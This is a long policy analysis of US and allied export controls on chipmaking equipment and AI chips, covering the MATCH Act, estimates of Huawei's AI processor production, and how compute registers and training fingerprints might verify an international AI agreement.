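American components give BIS more leverage. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources for DUV scanners in San Diego. BIS could license their export on condition that ASML doesn't put them in scanners for China. BIS would then control a plainly American part and wouldn't have to claim authority over the whole Dutch machine. Gigaphoton in Japan also makes these light sources, so ASML might be able to switch suppliers unless the Japanese government cooperated.

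The foreign direct product rule reaches furthest because it depends on how an item was made, so it can cover items with no American parts. In August 2020 BIS applied a version of the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the next month. TSMC was willing to comply, but it could do so only if it knew who the customer was, and front companies later allegedly bought chips for Huawei.

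### One scanner, step by step

If ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to one of SMIC's advanced factories in Shanghai, its lawyers have to work out whether the sale needs an American licence as well as a Dutch one.

US jurisdiction over a lithography machine depends first on where the machine is and where it was made. BIS can't claim a machine as an American export if it was made abroad and has never been in the United States.

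Next they add up the controlled American parts. In this example, these make up 15 per cent of the machine's value, below the usual 25 per cent threshold. BIS has set the threshold at zero for this type of scanner when it is going to an advanced factory, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. The Dutch did that in September 2024, so the 25 per cent threshold applies and the scanner passes.

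The next part of the test concerns how the machine was made. Under the December 2024 tool rule, a tool can qualify as a direct product if it contains even one chip made with American technology or equipment. Most chip factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so almost any modern chip counts. The scanner contains many such chips, so it meets this requirement.

The December rule also depends on the buyer. It covers the most advanced tools going anywhere in China, and a wider range going to companies specially marked on the Entity List, including SMIC factories. The scanner would then need an American licence.

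The last step is the exemption BIS gives to 33 countries. The Netherlands is one of them, so ASML needs only the Dutch licence. If BIS removed the Netherlands from the list, ASML's machine would need a US licence as well, even if its parts and the rest of the test stayed the same.

### Four attempts at coordination

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international body for dual-use export controls. It has 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia, but not China. The members agree on a common list of goods, and each country makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the list need consensus, so Russia can block them.

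Wassenaar's list covers lithography using the same formula and 45-nanometre limit as the US rule, but with a k1 of 0.35 instead of 0.25. For an immersion scanner, the formula gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, which is above the limit, so the scanner is not covered. With the American k1, the result is about 36 nanometres and the scanner is covered. Changing k1 at Wassenaar would require Russia's agreement, so the three main toolmaking countries changed their own rules instead.

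On 27 January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington that none of their governments published. Japan's rules followed in July and the Dutch rules in September. They covered many of the same tools as the American rules, but neither country stopped its companies from servicing machines at advanced Chinese factories. Outsiders can't tell whether the two allies had refused an American request to stop this servicing or had agreed to it and not followed through.

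In September 2024 new rules took effect in the United States on the 6th, the Netherlands on the 7th and Japan on the 8th. The American rule included a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets exporters send certain items to countries with equivalent controls without applying for a licence. These items include some chipmaking equipment and technology for the latest transistors. The exception makes trade among the partners easier but doesn't affect what any of them sells to China.

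The December 2024 tool rule combined a threat with an exemption. BIS claimed authority over a large share of the world's chipmaking tools but gave up most of that claim for the 33 countries, without requiring them to match American rules on servicing.

The most recent grouping is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea were among the countries that signed its founding declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but didn't sign there. The declaration mentions protecting sensitive technology, but it isn't a treaty and doesn't commit anyone to refuse an export licence.

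### What the partners tell one another

Wassenaar members notify one another when they refuse licences for listed goods. For most dual-use goods, they send summaries of these refusals twice a year. These reports do not cover immersion scanners that are not on the Wassenaar list.

The EU has a stricter arrangement. If Germany refuses to license a sale, it must inform the other member states, and a government that receives an application for essentially the same sale within three years must consult Germany before approving it. The Dutch government can therefore find out that a Chinese buyer has already tried to buy elsewhere in the EU. No public agreement gives BIS the same right.

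The information the Dutch government passes to Washington is secret. To estimate China's chip production, BIS would need each machine's model, factory and delivery date. A shared list of license refusals would help less, because it would cover machines that Chinese factories didn't get.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would replace much of this informal coordination with a deadline. Its final text isn't public yet. The early versions, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), both from April, differed widely. Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, offered the Act again in June as an amendment to the defence bill.

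| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| US list of covered tools and factories | 60 days after enactment | 90 days |
| Deadline for allied governments | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Chinese chipmakers covered by name or by reference to another law | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC |
| Servicing at covered factories | Needs a licence, which officials should refuse | Needs a licence, with no clear policy of refusal |
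| Expiry | None | After five years |

Press reports still give different deadlines. In November IO+ reported 150 days, and in December Hindustan Times reported eight months, which matches the House text. If President Trump signed the bill on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027 under the Senate version and 17 August 2027 under the House version. The extensions would move those dates to 17 August and 16 October, respectively.

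#### Tools and factories

Both versions would restrict certain tools for the whole of China and a wider set of goods for particular factories. The countrywide restrictions would cover a tool if China can't make a comparable one in large enough quantities. Under the Senate bill, China would pass that test only if its companies could meet 75 per cent of demand from China and the other countries of concern, with a machine that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be just as willing to use. To apply the test, BIS would need a regular estimate of how many tools Chinese companies make and how good they are, which would also be useful for monitoring.

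The House text's minimum list automatically covers everything in the two main US control-list entries for chipmaking and testing equipment. It also appears to cover every immersion scanner, however large its overlay error. If so, the 1980i would no longer benefit from just missing the strictest American limit. Tom's Hardware understated this coverage when it reported that DUV lithography was the only category left under the countrywide prohibition after an April amendment removed cryogenic etching tools.

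The second group covers any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, the sites of the companies in the table, and China's own toolmakers. The toolmakers matter because a Chinese etching machine may contain imported power generators or valves. The Senate bill also covers companies that have joint ventures or research agreements with the named firms. According to Sen. Ricketts's office (2026), the countrywide prohibition exempts factories under American or allied control. In the legislative texts, the exemption applies to existing factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix in China.

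#### If the talks fail

American officials would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. They would aim to get each supplier country to adopt the same controls or others with "the same practical effect". Germany could count as a supplier country, along with the Netherlands and Japan, because the bill covers components.

Under the bill texts, an ally must put its own controls into effect to avoid American ones. Progress can justify the one-time extension, but only if American officials also explain what they have done to stop Chinese factories from stockpiling. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, describes a looser requirement, saying the Commerce Department would act alone if allies couldn't "demonstrate progress" by the deadline.

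If a country misses the deadline, Commerce would have to extend its jurisdiction to covered tools exported from there. Under the House text, it could do this by removing the country's exemption, claiming authority over the tools directly, or restricting what foreign companies do with essential American components. The text also mentions an existing ban on servicing illegally exported goods. That ban looks like a weak basis for stopping the servicing of scanners that ASML sold with every licence it needed.

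The Senate version leaves the administration more room to delay than the House version does. It triggers controls on a country only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that waiting longer would damage national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could put off that certification, although it would miss a legal deadline. Under the House version, controls take effect unless officials certify that every supplier country has complied.

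The House text of the Act expires after five years, which doesn't fit ChinaTalk's description of the Act as making controls almost immutable. Both texts let officials lift the American controls once an ally has matched them. In the House version, officials must first tell Congress how they will monitor the ally's rules, and they must restore the American controls if the ally's licensing practice becomes materially weaker. They could hardly judge that without knowing how many licences the ally granted and to which factories. The Act doesn't oblige allies to share this information, but they would have a strong reason to do so.

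#### From a servicing ban to a servicing licence

The original House bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, would have asked allies to deny licences for servicing at covered factories. Eastland reports that negotiators have softened this, so the bill will require companies to get US permission to service restricted tools but won't ban the servicing.

The House committee text had already moved in that direction, though not clearly. It requires a licence for servicing but includes no instruction to refuse one. However, a later passage requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", and it comes just after a passage that sets a presumption of denial for exports. If that wording survives, an administration could read it as either allowing servicing or nearly banning it.

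For monitoring, a licence could be much more useful than a ban. The bill defines servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and process adjustments. The licensing government would learn from an application to service a scanner where the machine is and that someone wants to keep it running. Applications for process adjustments might also show which factories are trying to improve repeated patterning. Some ASML staff work at customers' sites full time, so the company couldn't apply before every visit. Officials would probably have to license each machine or factory for a fixed period, and could require regular reports as a condition.

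If US officials refused nearly every application, they would get this information once, and then the engineers would leave. If an ally adopted its own licence requirement, the applications would go to that ally's government, and US officials would again depend on what that government chose to share.

### Compulsion or consent?

Supporters of compelling allies can point to servicing, where four years of diplomacy haven't persuaded the Netherlands or Japan to match the American restriction. Both allies agreed faster to limit sales, restricting their best tools within a year, although Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime.

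They also argue that the present rules treat American companies unfairly. ChinaTalk says servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied company's income. That is far too high for ASML, whose figure was about 4 per cent in 2025. The complaint is still reasonable, since Lam Research and Applied Materials must refuse work that Tokyo Electron can accept. The House text tries to prevent this by barring any extension that would leave American companies at a disadvantage.

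The Dutch government objects to the Act on sovereignty grounds and also argues that voluntary cooperation works better. IO+ adds that the Act could undermine trust in frameworks such as Wassenaar. Losing that trust would matter little for controls on chipmaking tools, because Russia's veto already prevents Wassenaar from doing much.

Losing Dutch help with enforcement would be more serious. BIS can't search ASML's offices in Veldhoven or demand files from the Dutch customs service. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws on an EU list. The EU could add the MATCH Act to that list, and ASML would then face penalties for obeying it.

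The best precedent is the 1980i, which BIS restricted on its own in October 2023 and the Dutch government began to license 11 months later. Compulsion worked without ending cooperation. But the US restriction affected one family of machines at a few factories, and the Dutch could regain control by adopting a rule they were willing to defend. The MATCH Act calls for a presumption of denial for many more tools, which the Dutch government has rejected.

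The United States could in theory fine ASML, seize its assets or cut it off from American technology. Cutting it off would be the harshest penalty, but it may be hard to use. It would interrupt the supply of scanners to TSMC and to American factories, so a large fine is a more credible threat.

Another objection is that foreign companies will remove American parts from their machines. That can work under the 25 per cent threshold, because a company just above the limit can replace a few components. It doesn't work under the Act's test, which covers tools with any controlled American content and tools containing chips made with American equipment. To avoid the test, a toolmaker would also have to find chips from a factory that uses no relevant American machines. Nobody can do that for a modern scanner today. But the Act would give European and Japanese suppliers a long-term reason to develop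 alternatives, and each one they developed would weaken BIS's claim.

The costs would also extend beyond the AI industry. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and Hindustan Times notes that China couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines. Allied carmakers would be among the customers paying more for those chips.

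### How China could retaliate

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its first order on DUV scanners, China announced licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In December 2024, it banned their export to the United States the day after BIS issued its tool rule. China cited national security both times, but the timing looks deliberate. IO+ reports that Beijing could respond to the MATCH Act by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States.

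China has also copied the American legal technique. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, or if they were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. It suspended the rules a month later as part of the trade truce with Washington. If China reinstated them, ASML might need Chinese permission to ship a scanner to Taiwan because of the magnets inside it, and Beijing would learn from the application where the scanner was going.

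China recently put this kind of pressure on the Dutch. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. European carmakers began to run short of simple chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

Under China's 2026 decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, ASML could face penalties in China if it stopped servicing SMIC's machines on American orders, and in the United States if it continued. A licence requirement makes this conflict less certain, because BIS might approve the work, but a Chinese customer could still object to ASML sending details of the customer's factory to Washington.

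So far, Beijing has responded publicly only with words. China has repeatedly accused Congress of using the three chip bills to turn trade and technology into weapons, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The newspaper also reported that the Trump administration had given Congress technical advice on the MATCH Act without endorsing it. Japanese and EU leaders should have a chance to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December.

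## Estimating how many AI chips factories can make

A foundry outside China knows how many chips it makes for each customer, but it does not always know who the customer really is. A factory inside China can sell processors to a Chinese data centre without an export licence, so foreign governments have to estimate its output from the machines and memory it can get.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

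Until January 2025, a foundry largely relied on its customers to tell it how powerful their chips would be. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given foundries one warning sign: a product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors probably needed a licence. But BIS found that some chips with fewer transistors were also fast enough to need one. A customer could also order dies (individual pieces of silicon) just below the transistor threshold and pay another company to package them together into a faster product. Contracts could forbid the foundry to study the design file, and even an engineer who read it might struggle to work out the chip's speed.

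The January 2025 rule is based on the manufacturing process, which the foundry can verify. A foundry or packaging firm must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre process or better is a controlled data-centre chip. This presumption covers many harmless chips, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes three ways to overcome it.

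If BIS has approved a chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised", the foundry can accept the designer's statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or certain mostly allied countries, have no parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information about itself.

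The other two ways depend on a transistor count. Either the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, or one of 24 approved packaging firms does so. For packages without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. The count covers every die in the package, so splitting a processor into smaller dies no longer keeps it under the limit.

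Foundries also send BIS quarterly reports on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report names the designer, the products and the quantity sold, and includes a vetting form with questions such as whether anyone appears to be overpaying. Reports for the quarter to 31 October 2026 were due on 30 November. The quarterly reports don't cover approved designers such as Nvidia, which order most of the world's AI chips, so they give BIS details about newer customers but not TSMC's total output.

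Authorised status was meant to be temporary. After a deadline, designers can keep it only by applying for approval, and then for at most 180 days. BIS has moved that deadline from 13 April to 31 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies*.

### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

In 2024 Huawei got around US controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, according to Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company, although Sophgo also designed its own chips. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The case became public in October 2024, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die in a Huawei AI processor. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same day it announced the foundry rule.

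CSIS's figure of more than 2 million chips may be too low. At a hearing in July 2026, Representative Young Kim cited a TechInsights figure of about 3 million, according to United Daily News' *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定* (2026). A rough calculation supports the higher number. If a wafer cost $10,000, Huawei's $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of the size Huawei used, so 3 million good dies would need a yield of 75 per cent, which is plausible for TSMC. But this figure counts dies, and Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two, so 3 million dies would make at most 1.5 million processors.

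The old warning sign probably wouldn't have caught this order. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made on a 7-nanometre process, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, Huawei's die of roughly 665 square millimetres would have about 44 billion transistors, which is below the old limit of 50 billion but well above the new one of 30 billion. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, also couldn't have become an approved or authorised designer, so under the 2025 rule TSMC would have had to refuse the order or apply for a licence. BIS would have learned the customer's name and the quantity from an application.

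A front company in a better location, such as a Taiwanese designer with hidden Chinese owners, might still succeed by claiming authorised status and understating its chip's speed. If TSMC then classed the chip as uncontrolled, the order might not appear in the quarterly reports. Detection would depend on TSMC's staff asking why an unknown company wanted a million very large dies.

### The November 2026 changes

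Kim was worried about Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore. She asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether a foundry needed permission to make AI chips for a designer outside the restricted countries if BIS hadn't approved that designer. Kessler replied that making advanced chips for a front company was already illegal and that the rule had no loophole. This didn't really answer her question, because a foundry may not know that its customer is a front. The foundry rule's worldwide licence requirement also appears to have depended on a paragraph from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had stopped enforcing.

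Four months later BIS tightened the rule. According to The National Law Review (2026), a foundry now needs a licence to send a controlled AI chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS also closed both transistor-count routes to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, certain other countries of concern or the five newly controlled countries. A Singapore start-up may therefore need BIS's approval for a 7-nanometre chip even if its performance is far below the limits.

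Legitimate companies bear some of the burden. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers of advanced chips can't qualify as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. But BIS will learn about designers it previously had no reason to examine.

### From machines to wafers

No foreign government receives a document when SMIC makes a wafer for Huawei in Shanghai, so analysts start their estimates with SMIC's machines. For example, suppose an immersion scanner averages 150 wafers an hour, after allowing for maintenance and changeovers. In a 720-hour month, it can make 108,000 exposures. If each 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 exposures because of repeated patterning, one scanner can support about 2,700 wafers a month.

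At that rate, 17 scanners could support 45,000 wafers a month. China has perhaps 300 immersion scanners, most of which presumably print older types of chip. The total number of scanners therefore sets a very high upper limit on advanced chip production, so an analyst needs other evidence of how many scanners the factories use for advanced chips.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. According to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, the Wall Street Journal gives a lower figure for all Chinese chipmakers, about 30,000 a month in 2025, and says they plan to exceed 500,000 by 2030. The 2025 figures may differ partly because SemiAnalysis forecast year-end capacity.

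The 2030 plan is very ambitious because China would have to add almost as much advanced capacity in about four years as SMIC has for all its chips. SMIC's total capacity was 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month in September 2026, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. That equals about 500,000 12-inch wafers a month, the size used for advanced chips. In the scanner example, making that many would take about 185 machines doing nothing else.

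SMIC's published total doesn't show how much of its capacity is advanced, and Huawei's own factories are even harder to assess. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, which draws on SemiAnalysis, says those factories could soon rival or surpass SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis also says that not all of them are subject to export controls.

Analysts also have to allow for how long production takes. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in December 2026 would become a processor around August 2027.

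### From wafers to processors

Suppose a factory sets aside 5,000 wafers a month for an AI processor, each wafer has room for 80 dies, and 35 per cent of the dies work. These numbers are illustrative:

5,000 wafers × 80 dies × 35 per cent = 140,000 working dies

That is enough for 70,000 two-die processors a month, if there is enough memory. Each Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of HBM, which takes eight of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled, so 70,000 processors need 560,000 stacks a month. The table shows how output changes with yield and memory supply.

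| Yield | Processors a month with ample memory | With 400,000 stacks | With 200,000 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 40,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| 35 per cent | 70,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| 50 per cent | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

The same 5,000 wafers can therefore produce from 25,000 to 100,000 processors. Some units also fail during packaging, when the factory joins the dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent survive this step, which would cut every figure in the table by a fifth. When memory limits production, even a perfect estimate of SMIC's yield wouldn't improve the estimate of finished processors.

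Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because one defect can ruin it. A standard approximation is:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. With the same defect density, the yield would be about 18 per cent for the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies and 35 per cent for a die of 400 square millimetres. (Designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, so actual yields may be higher.)

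This is probably why Huawei's newest processor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, much smaller than those in the 910C. A wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies, of which 50 would work, whereas only 14 of the larger dies on a wafer would work. That makes 25 processors per wafer instead of seven. An analyst who kept using the old die size would badly underestimate Huawei's output.

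### What Huawei is making in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It bases the 2026 estimate on the memory available for each model. The last column below is calculated from the chips' speeds and Epoch AI's total.

| Processor | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
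| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

More than 40 per cent of this computing power depends on foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before the US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The estimate of smuggled HBM is much weaker, because it assumes that unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue came from illegal sales at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI itself calls it highly speculative.

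Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million processors matches what unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Each of these processors has two dies, so that would be enough for about 800,000 processors, little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

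Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power that Chinese designers produce, which implies a national total of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

The next table compares Huawei's output with imported and smuggled chips.

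| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 together | 660,000 |
| Chips BIS approved for China by May 2026, if all were H200s | 879,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, August to October 2026, if all were H200s | 80,000 to 96,000 |
| Nvidia's worldwide production in 2026 | 23 million |

The first and third rows are almost equal. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip that BIS approved, China would have received about as much computing power as Huawei can make in a year. Smuggling has brought in roughly 330,000 H100-equivalents a year, a bit more than a third of Huawei's 2026 output. All the Chinese figures are tiny beside Nvidia's production, and Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of it.

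These comparisons use peak speed. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips do less useful work than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei's chips compare better on memory bandwidth, which peak speed doesn't measure.

### Why the estimates disagree

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is four times as high, most likely because the two were counting different things. Kessler was describing production capacity, which may have meant only what Chinese factories could make, while Epoch AI counted every finished processor. Many of the processors Huawei finished in 2025 contained Korean memory and dies that TSMC had already made.

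If that is right, both numbers could be roughly correct, but a count of chips made in China shows how independent its industry is, while a count of finished processors shows how much computing power its developers received. BIS hasn't published its calculation, so outsiders can't tell whether it left out the TSMC dies or expected them to run out sooner. Kessler also had an interest in a low figure, because it suggested that the controls were working.

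Analysts also disagree about what limits production. Epoch AI says it is HBM, and the wafer arithmetic supports this. Huawei would need about 4,500 wafers a month to make Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s in a year, assuming 50 good dies per wafer and an 80 per cent packaging yield. That is a tenth of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have by the end of 2025. But World Journal reports that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 is advanced manufacturing capacity. Phone chips and other AI chips take many of SMIC's wafers, and the yield could be much worse than 35 per cent.

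*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at an event in September, Huawei moved up the launch of its next training chip by three quarters and admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand. An earlier launch date is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei will make.

### What will make counting harder

Estimates should become easier for a while once the foreign HBM stockpile runs out, because Huawei's output will then depend more on Chinese memory makers. CXMT, the largest, could make about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects its capacity to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. But as CXMT grows, foreign suppliers' sales records will cover less of China's memory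 supply.

Stockpiled scanners cause a similar problem. A factory could store one and install it in 2028, so a fall in ASML's sales to China wouldn't mean a fall in new capacity.

Chinese toolmakers' sales do not appear in foreign sales records. These toolmakers include SiCarrier, which Huawei launched, and NAURA, which sells etching and deposition machines. In March 2026 NAURA introduced a hybrid bonder, which joins two dies face to face through tiny copper pads. Huawei plans to use this technique to stack layers of circuitry in its AI processors from 2030. An analyst would then need to know how many layers each processor has to estimate the number of processors from the number of wafers.

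Most foreign hybrid bonders can be exported without a licence, but suppliers' accounts give some clues about China's purchases. At Besi, a Dutch supplier, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Chinese packaging firms may be preparing to make more AI chips, though Besi's customers also use bonders for other products.

A Chinese EUV machine would change the calculation most. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, although people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect usable Chinese machines until after 2030, and analysts cited by World Journal think China needs at least a decade to catch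 up with existing EUV technology. On 30 November 2026, the state-run Global Times still quoted an expert who called the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck.

Once Chinese factories used such a machine, estimates based on ASML's immersion scanners would be too low, and people outside China might not notice for some time. Taking apart a new Huawei processor would probably provide the first firm evidence.

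### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he has a financial interest in selling to China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that selling the chips would help China's chip industry. He also has an interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

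Huang's argument is strongest on software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to find and report such problems, which helps Huawei fix them. Because of chip controls, Huawei also gains customers who would otherwise choose Nvidia.

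But customers can't supply Huawei with the machines and memory it lacks. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to rely on repeated patterning, which is slow and costly. The HBM controls have forced Huawei to use slower memory in half of its 2026 processors. Epoch AI concludes that export controls have made it far harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete, and Epoch AI's production figures support this. The controls on chips may well have increased demand for Huawei's processors, while the controls on tools and memory limited how many it could make.

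Nobody can observe how quickly China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before the Dutch let ASML's EUV licence lapse, so some of the effort would have happened anyway. The H200 decision is the closest test of Huang's claim. When the United States allowed sales again, China restricted the imports. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned large AI companies that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. At least in 2026, China kept trying to replace Nvidia even after the United States lifted its ban.

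## Whether export controls could verify an international AI agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train AI models above a certain size, each would want evidence that the other was complying. Export controls already give the US government some evidence about Chinese computing power. But chips that stay in the United States need no export licence, so licensing doesn't track the chips that a Chinese negotiator would probably ask about first.

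### What inspectors would need

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Each country has to show that its declared AI projects follow the rules, and that it has no undeclared ones. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Inspectors would need an inventory of chips, a way to find chips not listed in it, and evidence of what the chips are doing. They would also need the inspected country to let them in.

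| Requirement | What export controls supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventory | Licence files and sellers' reports on chips sent abroad | Chips in the United States, older exports that needed no licence, and chips made in China |
| Finding undeclared chips | Tool sales, trade data and smuggling investigations | An accurate count of Chinese production |
| Evidence of use | Declared end uses and some data centres' customer records | What customers actually ran |
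| Consent to inspection | Conditions that buyers accept in return for chips | Consent from a country that isn't buying, and any right for it to inspect the seller |

Evidence of how chips are used is the hardest to get. Baker and colleagues describe six possible sources. Chips could log their own activity, devices on the network cables could record what the chips send one another, and sensors could measure how much power they draw. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and espionage could expose a project that the equipment missed. Baker and colleagues think that any of the six, fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. But they expect that cheaters could evade the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems.

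Avellar sees export controls as a chance to test verification methods before a treaty depends on them. BIS could, for example, require a trial as a condition of a licence for a data centre in Malaysia. A failure in that trial would do much less damage than a failure under a treaty.

### A chip register and a record of training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but chips are physical objects that only a few companies make and that officials can count. One of the paper's proposals is an international register in which each chip would have a unique identifier. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so that auditors could find out who last held a missing chip.

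The register would work only if nobody could make many chips outside it. The authors think it would be difficult to build a secret factory for "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. That is probably right, but Huawei's suppliers could cause a problem without being secret or state of the art. If China stayed out, the register would omit their entire output.

A register shows who owns chips, not what they compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check that too. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

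During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights. Under Shavit's plan, software built into the chip would save a copy of that part at random moments and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. The developer would keep a training transcript containing the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.

Inspectors would later pick chips at random from the register, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the fingerprinted weights. The inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trust, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over its data. A genuine transcript would show how large the training run was and whether it broke the rules.

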